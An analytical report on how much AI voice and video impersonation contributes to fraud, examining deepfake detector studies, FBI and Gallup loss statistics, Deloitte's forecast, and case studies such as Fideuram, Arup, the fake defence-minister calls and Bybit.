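Automatic detectors can do much better than people on the kinds of fake they were trained on. The detector in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time. But a fraudster may use a system that the detector wasn't trained on.

In *Warning*, a 2023 study by Mai and colleagues, detectors of fake speech had a perfect AUC of 1 on familiar kinds of data but only 0.25 on unfamiliar data. That is worse than chance, because they usually rated real speech as more suspicious than fake speech. Human listeners scored about 0.74. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats*, Erukude, Marella and Veluru (2026) report that detectors' AUC scores fell by 50% for video and 48% for audio on deepfakes collected outside the laboratory.

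A detector that catches most fakes may still be useless if it also rejects real people. In *Is this real?*, a study of short videos, one detector caught 83% of the deepfakes but accepted only 14% of the real videos. Its overall accuracy was 49%, compared with 63% for human viewers.

Live calls make detection harder still. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* explains that telephone and conferencing software compresses and filters sound in ways that can hide the traces a detector needs. A detector that takes minutes to reach a correct answer may also be too late. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid ran existing detectors on their recorded calls and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same percentage of fakes as it wrongly flags of real people. The rate was 23% for the best audio detector and 33% for the best video detector. A detector that read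 only the transcripts did better, at 8%, but it was recognising a language model's choice of words, which would not help against a human fraudster speaking through a voice converter.

### Whether the imitation is superhuman

An AI clone can at best match the person it copies, so the fair comparison for quality is with a human impersonator. AI seems to be better than human impersonators, though the evidence is indirect. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, a 2024 study by Groh and colleagues, tested whether people could spot fabricated videos of US presidents. Participants spotted 83% of the fakes when an actor supplied the voice and 72% when a text-to-speech system did.

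The gap is larger for faces. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed people silent videos of celebrities, deepfakes and human look-alikes. Participants identified the look-alikes correctly 95% of the time but accepted 32% of the deepfakes of familiar people as genuine. However, a look-alike is not a trained impersonator, and neither study involved a live conversation. The best human mimics might still be better than a voice converter at reproducing someone's accent, rhythm and favourite expressions.

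Live AI voice imitation isn't superhuman in speed, because a human mimic answers without any processing delay and a voice converter can only come close to that. The converter may need less preparation, since NCC Group's model took a few hours to train and an impressionist might need much longer to learn a new voice.

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with one service, far more than any mimic could be expected to imitate well. This advantage in scale doesn't extend to the number of simultaneous calls, because live conversion needs a human speaker on each one. Ten fraudsters can hold only ten conversations at a time unless an AI system does the talking.

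AI's clearest advantage over human impersonators is cost. The service that Barrington and colleagues used was available for as little as $5 a month, far less than a professional impressionist would charge for regular work. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults, who rated some AI voices about as persuasive as human ones. The researchers estimated that scam calls would be unprofitable with human callers on US wages but viable with several AI models. They therefore consider cheap automation, rather than superhuman persuasion, the main present danger.

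### What a clone lacks

A voice model doesn't contain the memories of the person it imitates. In live conversion, the human caller has to know what the director calls the treasurer in private, what the two of them agreed at lunch and which supplier the company is arguing with, or else avoid those subjects. NCC Group therefore gave its cloned voice to a specialist in telephone deception, who first studied the target's way of speaking, learned the company's internal procedures and prepared scripts to keep the conversation on course.

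An open-ended question can help expose a text-to-speech system, because a longer answer gives the listener more chances to notice an artificial voice. If the caller is using live voice conversion, it is better to ask something only the real person could answer, since a more accurate voice would not help the caller answer it. However, a fraudster who had already read the director's email might know the answer.

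## What do cybercrime loss data show about AI's share?

If AI impersonation already causes outsized harm, some of that harm should appear in crime statistics. The most detailed American figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) carried an AI tag, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

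Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* notes that this was the first report in the centre's 25 years with a section on AI. There is therefore no earlier figure to compare with the $893 million.

### Where the AI-tagged losses are

| Type of crime | AI-tagged losses | All losses | AI share | Mean loss, AI-tagged | Mean loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
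| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Technical and customer support fraud | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Family "distress" calls (part of the row above) | just over $5 million | – | – | – | – |
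| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Ransomware | $0 | $32.3 million | 0% | $0 | $9,000 |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% | $39,900 | $20,700 |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-tagged losses. The FBI describes criminals who use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations and make fake videos of celebrities and executives endorsing an investment. Some of this is impersonation, but little of it requires a live imitation of someone the victim knows. Much of it depends instead on the ability to write convincing messages in large numbers.

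Live imitation should matter most in business email compromise, government impersonation and distress calls, where a criminal pretends to be a relative in trouble. AI-tagged losses in these three groups total about $42 million, or 0.2% of all losses reported to the centre. That total probably includes a lot of fraud without a cloned voice, since the FBI says criminals also use chatbots to write emails in an executive's name. It is unclear from the wording whether the $5 million for distress calls covers only those that used AI or all of them, but the sum is small either way.

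The loss figures leave out some of the harm. Extortion and harassment account for 2,527 of the AI-tagged complaints but only $4.4 million of the losses. In the employment frauds the FBI describes, an applicant uses a fake voice in an online job interview, usually to get into a company's network rather than to take a payment. The zero losses reported for AI-tagged ransomware (software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays) are also weak evidence that it did no financial harm. Only 16 ransomware complaints had the AI tag, some victims give no figure for their loss, and the FBI's ransomware totals exclude lost business, wages and repairs.

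### What the AI tag records

The FBI defines an AI-related complaint as one in which the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts at the centre review complaints "as appropriate" and may add such labels, but a complaint can be labelled without anyone establishing that the criminals used AI.

The tag can therefore miss a lot of AI use. Victims who don't suspect that a voice was artificial have no reason to mention AI, and they are less likely to suspect a better imitation. If voice clones became perfect, tagged complaints about them might even fall. Victims also can't see whether a criminal used a language model to translate a message or research a company.

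But the tag can also include frauds that were carried out without AI. Someone who lost their savings to a fund that claimed to trade with AI would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the fund had no software at all. Others may mistake a human caller's voice for an AI-generated one. In the listening experiments described earlier, people often judged real voices to be artificial.

The FBI notes that only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses was tagged as involving AI, and takes this to show that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because it would look the same if most investment frauds used no AI.

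Secondhand accounts tend not to distinguish between mentioning AI and using it. Infosecurity Magazine reports the $893 million as losses to "AI-enabled fraud". *New FBI Report* (2026), an article from AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes the same figure as losses "tied to AI-related scams" and gives voice cloning in family distress calls as an example, though distress calls account for less than 1% of the total.

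### Complaints missing from the categories

The AI section of the FBI report lists tagged complaints by type of crime. The categories add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which is short of the headline figures by 8,868 complaints and $95 million.

Double counting can't explain the difference. The FBI assigns each complaint only one type of crime, and double counting would make the categories add up to more than the total. The FBI also has an "other" category, which should cover unusual cases.

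The same problem affects the report as a whole. Its categories for all crime include 768,452 of the 1,008,597 complaints and $20.30 billion of the $20.88 billion lost. The complaints outside these categories evidently involve much less money than average, and many may involve none.

The report also gives two different figures for complaints that involved both AI and cryptocurrency. The AI section lists 7,623 complaints with losses of $659 million, while the cryptocurrency section lists 8,712 complaints with losses of $742 million. The $83 million difference is close to the $95 million missing from the AI categories. The AI section's tables may leave out a group of complaints that the other totals include. If so, most of the missing money was lost in cryptocurrency frauds, but the FBI does not explain either discrepancy.

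The gap makes little difference to the overall share, but it could matter more for a single type of crime. AI-tagged complaints account for 4.3% of losses in the headline figures and 3.9% in the category figures. If all of the missing $95 million belonged to business email compromise, the AI-tagged share of losses from that crime would rise from 1% to about 4%. That is unlikely if most of the money was in cryptocurrency, because companies nearly always lose money to these frauds by bank transfer.

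### Whether AI frauds cost more

The average AI-tagged complaint reported a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which causes unusually large losses, makes up 32% of categorized AI-tagged complaints, compared with 9% of all categorized complaints.

Comparing frauds of the same type removes that problem but not others. In business email compromise, the average loss was $224,000 with the tag and $123,000 overall. But only 135 complaints had the tag, so a single loss of about $13.8 million among them would account for the whole difference.

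The FBI doesn't give medians for these groups, so its report doesn't show whether such a case exists. But losses of this kind are usually very uneven. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites an older set of IC3 complaints in which the mean loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. If the losses followed a Pareto distribution (a standard model for quantities such as wealth, where a few people hold most of the total) with that ratio of mean to median, the top 1% of victims would account for 78% of the money lost.

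A single extreme loss is less likely to explain the high average for investment fraud, which had 4,356 AI-tagged complaints. But criminals may save their best fakes for richer targets. People who lost more may also describe the fraud in greater detail, which makes them more likely to mention AI. Either would raise the average loss among AI-tagged complaints even if AI didn't increase anyone's loss.

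The pattern also isn't consistent across types of fraud. AI-tagged losses were about a quarter smaller than average in technical support fraud and in romance and confidence fraud, although both often depend on long conversations with the victim. The FBI's averages also can't show whether AI makes a fraud more likely to succeed, because they don't include how many attempts failed.

### A survey of victims

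Complaint data miss victims who don't file complaints. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) avoids this problem by asking a representative sample of 5,173 American adults whether a scammer had tricked them or someone in their household out of money in 2025. A coalition of banks, telephone companies and technology firms funded the survey.

Gallup estimates that scams cost Americans about $68 billion that year. Respondents said 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. Only 13% of the scams were reported to federal law enforcement or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

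The 12% is more than five times the AI share of complaints to the FBI. One likely reason is that Gallup asked every victim about AI, whereas someone filing a complaint has to think of mentioning it. The two sources also cover different frauds. Gallup leaves out identity theft unless the criminal tricked the victim personally, and it asks about households, so it misses most thefts from companies, including frauds like the one against Fideuram.

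Gallup warns that AI may be hard for victims to detect, so the 12% measures what people believe happened to them. The figure also comes from a small sample of 472 scams, which means about 57 people said yes.

The $68 billion comes from a simple multiplication:

5.8% of adults scammed × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 average loss ≈ $68 billion

Reproducing the report's total requires multiplying the 15.1 million adults Gallup estimates were scammed by $4,371, the average for respondents' own losses. The more prominent average of $5,578 per scam would give $84 billion, but it includes scams against other members of the respondent's household, while the 15.1 million counts only people who said they had been deceived themselves.

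### How a few answers can drive an estimate

Gallup's total depends heavily on the largest losses. Half of the victims lost $500 or less, and three quarters lost $2,000 or less. Even if every victim had lost the maximum for their quarter, the lower three quarters would account for only about 12% of the money, so at least 88% must come from the top quarter, around 118 cases.

Florêncio and Herley explain why this is a problem. A survey that estimates a national total effectively calculates

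total = (N/n) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

where *N* is the population, *n* is the number of people who responded and *xᵢ* is the loss that person *i* reports. In Gallup's survey, N/n is about 51,700. One respondent who says they lost $100,000 therefore adds roughly $5 billion to the national estimate, whether the answer is true, exaggerated or a typing error.

Such errors don't cancel out, because someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft, the researchers discarded two of about 5,000 answers as invalid. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. The FTC's survey estimates were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, and Florêncio and Herley doubt that identity theft changed that much.

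Survey estimates of losses are even less reliable for rare crimes, because most respondents have no losses to report. Gallup surveyed more than 5,000 people, but its estimate of the average loss comes entirely from the about 300 who said they had been personally scammed.

Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring surveys that don't publish a median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. Gallup publishes one, along with its calculation and a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. But its mean loss per scam is 11 times the median, and Florêncio and Herley suggest that when this ratio is above about four, an accurate estimate would need an impractically large sample.

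The confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for false or mistaken answers. The $68 billion estimate may also be too low, because respondents described only the most expensive scam in their household. It also excludes children and any scams that people had forgotten or didn't want to discuss.

### Scaling up for unreported crime

To allow for unreported crime, the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies the FBI's losses by 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. This gives a "true" total of $148.2 billion for 2025, of which $6.3 billion relates to AI.

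The method overstates losses because victims are more likely to report large losses than small ones. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to the federal authorities, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. Official figures therefore contain a larger share of the money than of the cases, so a multiplier based on case counts is too high for dollars. The Federation also applies the multiplier to companies, which may well report at a different rate from individuals. This raises estimated losses from business email compromise from $3.0 billion to $21.6 billion.

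FTC data provide a rough check. AARP reports that the agency recorded $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025 from about 3 million complaints, with half of the losses from investment scams. Gallup's estimate is 4.3 times the FTC total. If victims of AI fraud are as likely to report it as other fraud victims, using this ratio instead of 7.1 would lower the estimate of AI-related losses from $6.3 billion to $3.8 billion.

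Adding the FTC's total to the FBI's would count some losses twice, even though the FBI collects reports of internet crime and the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly.

Estimates that aim to cover all cybercrime vary even more. Florêncio and Herley collected claims made within about two years of each other that ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. The larger figure came from an AT&T executive's written testimony to the US Senate. A difference that large suggests the people making these claims were measuring different things.

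### Deloitte's $40 billion forecast

In a widely repeated forecast, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that US fraud losses could grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027 as criminals took up generative AI. Auto Finance News described both figures as "losses tied to gen AI."

Deloitte's $12.3 billion is an estimate of total fraud losses, not of losses caused by generative AI. It is close to the FBI's 2023 total for all internet crime, $12.5 billion, and nearly all of the frauds in it could have happened without generative AI. The $40 billion is also a forecast of total fraud losses, assuming criminals have adopted the technology.

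According to a note at the end of Deloitte's article, its staff scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's data by how much generative AI might increase the risk. They then chose a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions about how quickly criminals would adopt AI. They based these rates on past trends and the judgment of Deloitte's fraud specialists, so the forecast assumes an effect of AI rather than measuring one. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* gives the conservative figure as about $22 billion, little more than half the $40 billion that most people quote.

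Deloitte's figures are also slightly inconsistent. At its stated annual growth rate of 32%, $12.3 billion would grow to $37 billion in four years. Reaching $40 billion would require annual growth of about 34%.

So far the forecast looks quite accurate for total losses. Growth of 32% a year would have produced $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But the close match doesn't show that the forecast was right about the cause. Deloitte singled out business email compromise as a crime that generative AI could greatly expand, with losses of about $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario. Those losses were $3.05 billion in 2025, so they would have to almost quadruple in two years.

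### The range of AI-related losses

Estimates of American losses to frauds involving AI in 2025 vary widely across these sources. The FBI's figure is $893 million, though the true loss could be lower because some of the tagged complaints may have involved no AI. Gallup's survey implies losses of about $8 billion, which is 12% of its $68 billion total, if scams with AI cost as much on average as those without. Applying the same percentage to Gallup's confidence interval gives a range of $4 billion to $14 billion. The true figure could be even higher if victims usually fail to notice AI.

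The range for live impersonation is even less certain, because neither the FBI nor Gallup counts it separately. AI-tagged losses from business email compromise, government impersonation and distress calls total $42 million, or $300 million with the Consumer Federation's generous multiplier. Both figures are small compared with total fraud, but they could be far too low if many clones go undetected. A single U.S. case the size of the €95 million Fideuram fraud could also more than triple the annual figure of $42 million.

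### Why none of this measures marginal harm

Even a perfect total for losses from frauds that used AI would not measure the harm AI added, because it would include money that the same criminals would have stolen anyway. The tag also doesn't capture losses that AI may have added in untagged complaints, for example by helping foreign criminals write fluent English, or losses it may have prevented by helping banks spot suspicious payments.

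Changes over time are more informative, although they can't isolate AI's share either. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025. Losses from investment fraud rose by 89%, and losses from government impersonation doubled. Losses from business email compromise rose by only 3%, from $2.95 billion to $3.05 billion, after a dip in 2024.

If the difficulty of imitating people had been holding fraud back, cheap voice cloning should have raised losses most in business email compromise, where an employee may know the executive's voice and rely on it as a check. A criminal posing as a government official can often use any confident voice, because the victim has never met the official. Yet business email compromise was not the category where losses grew fastest.

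This is evidence against a large effect of voice cloning on total losses up to 2025, but not against a smaller one. Most of these frauds may still rely on email alone, so even a steep rise in cloned calls would barely change the total. Companies may also have improved their checks over the same period, so that losses would have fallen without voice cloning.

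## What happened in the largest impersonation frauds, with and without AI?

Police, prosecutors and victims have described some individual frauds step by step. These accounts can show, at least roughly, what a cloned voice contributed to a particular theft, which national totals can't. The new frauds can also be compared with older ones, because criminals were stealing tens of millions by posing as executives, suppliers and ministers long before they could copy a voice cheaply.

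### Fideuram

The Fideuram theft of February 2026 is probably the largest known payment fraud against a single organisation in which criminals reportedly used a cloned voice. They targeted Paolo Molesini, then the bank's chairman, who could ask its finance department to send money abroad. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) reconstructs the events from a Milan court's seizure decree.

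On 23 February Molesini received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, chief executive of the parent bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. The impostor claimed that Intesa was urgently buying a foreign bank and had to pay through Fideuram to keep the deal secret. The message didn't come from the number Molesini knew as Messina's, but its familiar tone and references convinced him.

A second impostor then posed as Paolo Nastasi, a senior partner at the law firm A&O Shearman who had nothing to do with the fraud. According to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026), Molesini knew Nastasi and found the voice on the phone credible. The impostor asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent him a power of attorney that Intesa's top managers had apparently signed, along with eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper.

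The criminals also prepared the person who would make the payments. Fideuram's head of finance and treasury received a WhatsApp message, supposedly from the company's chief executive, telling him that Molesini would soon ask for urgent and confidential transfers. Molesini's request then seemed to confirm the message. The criminals didn't need to impersonate anyone at this last stage, because the real chairman was asking for the money.

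Williams gives the dates and destinations of the eleven transfers, which totalled €95.18 million. The first, for €4.98 million, went to a Portuguese company on 23 February. Six more went to other Portuguese companies the next day, and four totalling €42.6 million went to an account in Hong Kong on 25 February. That leaves about €47.6 million for the six payments on 24 February.

The Portuguese bank Banco BPI reported the transfers as suspicious on 25 February. Fideuram got the Hong Kong money back, and another €13.1 million remained blocked in Portugal. The rest moved quickly through foreign accounts and payment companies to cryptocurrency platforms.

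Accounts of the final loss differ slightly. Reuters reports that about €53 million was recovered and €36 million is missing, which leaves around €6 million unexplained. *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (il Giornale, 2026) gives the same missing sum but puts the recovery at €59 million. Williams's figures do add up, with €39.5 million missing. The final loss is therefore probably between €36 million and €40 million, if Fideuram eventually gets the blocked money too.

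The evidence that AI produced the lawyer's voice is weaker than it appears from the headlines. It comes from Italian press reports and two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Intesa and Fideuram both declined to comment. A good human mimic, or a stranger with a similar voice and well-forged papers, might have had the same effect.

Criminals were using secret takeovers as a pretext before good voice cloning existed. In 2018, a US court sentenced a man to 43 months in prison who belonged to a gang that posed as executives, invented secret takeovers and took just over $1 million. The only suspect named in the decree has the same name as this man. Williams stresses that this doesn't prove a connection, and Sky TG24 notes that the suspect's name may be a false identity.

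Besides the Fideuram case, Milan prosecutors are investigating two other frauds against banks that involved cloned voices, according to il Giornale. In one, a manager allegedly authorised about €24 million of payments in May 2026, and the money passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. The other, against a smaller institution, involved about €2 million. Prosecutors haven't linked the three cases.

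### Arup

Among very large payment frauds that used AI, the best documented is the theft from Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature, describes the police findings without naming the company. Someone posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office emailed an employee in Hong Kong and invited him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions.

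The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after the meeting (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*). Police told reporters that every other participant was fake, according to the Hong Kong news site HKFP. The employee then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling about HK$200 million ($25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, about a week after the first contact.

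Arup confirmed to Prakash that the criminals had used fake voices and images. It didn't confirm the amount, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, so the figure comes from the police. ENR puts Arup's profit for the year to March 2023 at $66 million. The loss would be more than a third of that, but Arup said the theft hadn't affected its financial stability.

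The police believe that the criminals in the Arup fraud made the video in advance from public recordings of the people they were imitating, and that the fake colleagues did not interact with the employee. Many accounts give the impression that he talked with them. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment orders by instant message. A question that needed an answer might have exposed the fraud. The case is therefore strong evidence that AI imitation can help steal a large sum, but not that it can do so in a live conversation.

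The same method worked again in Hong Kong that May. An employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer, then sent almost HK$4 million to a local account. The police again suspected that the fraudsters had altered public videos. The two deceptions were very similar, but the loss was only one fiftieth of Arup's, so factors other than the quality of the imitation must have mattered a great deal.

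Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, later tried to make a live deepfake of himself. He recalls in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that it took about 45 minutes with free software and wasn't particularly convincing. He calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" because the criminals never broke into Arup's computers.

### Two false defence ministers

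In two frauds about ten years apart, criminals posed as a defence minister and asked rich people to help pay ransoms for hostages. The frauds' nearly identical plots allow a more direct comparison of AI with older methods.

The Italian version began in early 2025, shortly after Iran released the journalist Cecilia Sala from a Tehran prison. The Star's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025) reports that callers imitated the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff. The callers asked leading businesspeople to send money abroad for Italians held in Iran and Syria.

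Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. The callers then allegedly asked him for another million. Crosetto publicly warned about the fraud, and investigators soon traced the money to the Netherlands and had it frozen. Later that month, ANSA (2025) reported that €980,000 was being returned to Moratti.

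The criminals also approached Giorgio Armani, the Prada executive Patrizio Bertelli and members of several industrial families. ANSA names at least ten people or families as targets, of whom only Moratti is known to have paid.

Prosecutors and Crosetto have described the voice as artificial, and several people heard it on the telephone, so this case is better evidence of live imitation than Arup. But some targets spoke to a false general or staff member whose real voice they had probably never heard, and a criminal could have played those parts without AI. People also received the money. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) describes two Dutch account holders who may have been acting for others.

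In the French version, which started in 2015, callers posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked for money to help free French hostages. In some Skype video calls, a man in a silicone mask sat in a dim room made to look like a minister's office. The gang approached more than 100 people and organisations. Only a handful paid, but they sent more than €50 million, most of it from the Aga Khan, the leader of the Ismaili Muslims, and the Turkish businessman İnan Kıraç. Banks froze some of the transfers. In 2020, a Paris court convicted Gilbert Chikli of organising the fraud and sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

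The French gang's mask and human callers brought in about 50 times as much as the cloned voice in the Italian fraud, but the mask wasn't necessarily more convincing. The French gang had much longer to work before the police stopped it, while Crosetto exposed the Italian fraud within days. Italian targets may also have remembered the French case. The share of targets who paid may even have been higher in Italy, at about one in ten, but the lists of who received a call are incomplete.

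The French case does show that a rough imitation can be enough. A poor video connection hid many of the mask's faults, and most targets did not know firsthand how the minister behaved.

### A failed call and an alleged $129 million scheme

Knowing private information about the person being impersonated did matter at Ferrari in July 2024. According to The Star, a caller posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, asked an executive to prepare a large sum for a deal in China. Press reports at the time described a convincing copy of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive became suspicious and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The voice was apparently good enough for the fraud, but the caller didn't know the title and hung up. Ferrari lost nothing.

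In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges in a much larger impersonation case, accusing three people of taking about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies. Nobody has been convicted, the three suspects are awaiting possible extradition, and lawyers for one deny the charges. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) appears to describe the same case in Australian dollars.

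The alleged method closely resembles the one used against Fideuram. Someone posing as a chief executive introduced a confidential deal, and someone posing as a lawyer, often under a real lawyer's name, supplied the payment details. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes fake video as well as fake voices.

In an October 2024 attempt against a New York investment bank, much of the persuasion came from ordinary preparation. It began with an email in the chief executive's name, sent through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached. Prosecutors have a handwritten script for the person playing the lawyer. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed the agreement, the lawyer was to reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. This made checking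 with a colleague seem like a breach of confidence. Brinsa reports that the employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million and that the bank's back office stopped it.

The $129 million is the total from many thefts. The largest loss listed in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) is about $11.5 million, from a British technology company. Others include $5.2 million from a pet food company in Florida and nearly $5 million from a group of hospitals in Missouri. If the group approached at least 2,000 companies, it took an average of no more than about $65,000 from each, so most attempts must have failed or brought in little.

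If the prosecutors are right, this one scheme took an average of about $43 million a year. That is more than the $30.3 million in business email compromise losses tagged as involving AI that were reported to the FBI in 2025, although some of the scheme's victims were outside the United States. The difference suggests that many companies either didn't report these frauds to the FBI or didn't mention AI when they did.

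### Large frauds by email

Some of the largest impersonation frauds did not imitate anyone's voice or face. Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook by posing as Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer that regularly sold equipment to both companies. He registered a company with the same name in Latvia and opened bank accounts for it. Employees at Google and Facebook then received emails asking them to pay what they owed Quanta into these accounts.

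Rimasauskas gave the banks forged invoices, contracts and letters to explain the large payments. About $99 million came from Facebook and $23 million from Google. Both companies later said they had recovered most or all of the money. A US court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2019.

This fraud exploited a real business relationship. The employees expected to pay Quanta large sums, so nobody had to persuade them that an unusual deal was genuine. A cloned voice would have added little, because they didn't need to recognise anyone to pay a familiar supplier.

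The fraud against FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, was closer to the attack on Fideuram. Around the start of 2016, an employee in the finance department received emails about a secret acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Walter Stephan. The company sent nearly €53 million, of which it stopped about €11 million and lost the other €42 million. FACC dismissed Stephan a few months later, although the criminals had only used his name.

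| Case | Who the criminals imitated | Main channels | Money sent | Money recovered | Evidence of AI imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fideuram, 2026 | Parent bank's chief executive and a lawyer | WhatsApp, telephone, forged papers | €95 million ($108 million) | €53–59 million, including blocked funds | Unnamed sources |
| Alleged US scheme, 2024–26 | Chief executives and lawyers | Email, telephone, video | $129 million from many companies | Unclear | Criminal charges, not yet tested in court |
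| Arup, 2024 | Chief financial officer and colleagues | Email, recorded video meeting, messages | HK$200 million ($26 million) | None reported | Police and the company |
| Italian minister, 2025 | Defence minister and staff | Telephone | Nearly €1 million | All or nearly all | Prosecutors and the minister |
| Ferrari, 2024 | Chief executive | Messages, telephone | Nothing | – | Press reports |
| French minister, from 2015 | Defence minister and staff | Telephone, video with a silicone mask | More than €50 million | Part | No AI |
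| Google and Facebook, 2013–15 | Equipment supplier | Email, forged papers | More than $120 million | Most, according to the companies | No AI |
| FACC, 2015–16 | Chief executive | Email | €53 million | €11 million | No AI |

### From a false identity to a network intrusion

In a payment fraud, criminals can usually take only what the deceived person is able to send. They can do far more damage if they use a false identity to get into an organisation's computers.

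In September 2023 a cyberattack caused room keys, slot machines and booking systems to fail at MGM Resorts' hotels and casinos, in some places for days. MGM told investors that the attack would reduce its earnings by about $100 million. According to an account attributed to the attackers, they found an employee's details on LinkedIn and posed as that person in a call to the company's IT help desk.

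If this account is right, the call only gave the attackers a way in. To shut down casinos, they had to gain wider control of MGM's systems, move through its network and lock important servers with ransomware. Researchers linked the attack to Scattered Spider, a loose group of hackers known for such calls, working with a ransomware gang that supplied the software. A caller who was good at imitation but knew nothing about networks would have got no further than one employee's account.

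A similar deception preceded the attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told members of Parliament that the attackers had used a sophisticated impersonation involving a third party, posing as a particular person whose details they had. The company suspended online orders for more than six weeks and initially expected the attack to reduce operating profit by about £300 million, before insurance and other savings. As at MGM, most of this damage came from what the intruders did once inside.

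There is no public evidence that AI imitated anyone's voice in either attack. Imitation probably wouldn't have helped much, because a help-desk worker at a large company rarely knows the employee who is calling. Sounding plausible and having the right personal details matter more than copying a voice exactly. A human caller was apparently enough in these cases, but AI could also make such calls. NCC Group's testers obtained password resets with cloned voices.

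The largest of these thefts involved even less imitation. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit, about 14 times as much as Fideuram sent. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

The hackers started with a developer at Safe, a company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. Investigators believe the hackers tricked the developer into running a malicious program, which gave them access to Safe's systems. They then changed the software so that Bybit's staff, including its chief executive, saw what looked like a routine transfer while approving one that handed over control of the funds.

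In the second deception, the thieves faked what a screen displayed rather than impersonating a person, which required detailed knowledge of Safe's software and Bybit's procedures. They also had to launder an enormous sum while the whole industry was watching. In April, Bybit's chief executive said about 4% of the money was frozen and more than a quarter could no longer be traced. Investigators haven't reported that AI imitation played any part.

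These intrusions show that a successful deception can lead to much larger losses than the payment frauds did. But they are poor evidence for the strong version of the claim, that imitation is enough by itself, because the attackers also had rare technical skills. They don't support the weak version either, since people managed the deception without AI. An AI that could make calls cheaply and around the clock might give such groups more ways in, but the damage would still depend on what they could do once inside.

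### How much AI added

The largest AI thefts are not clearly bigger than the largest older ones, which needed only email and forged documents. Fideuram sent about $108 million and Facebook $99 million, but Facebook's payments would be worth more than $130 million in 2026 prices. FACC's final loss of €42 million was slightly larger than Fideuram's, even before adjusting for inflation.

Fideuram lost control of its money much faster, making its payments over three days, while Rimasauskas's fraud lasted about two years. Molesini's authority over the finance department and the accounts already set up in Portugal and Hong Kong probably contributed at least as much to this speed as the cloned voice did.

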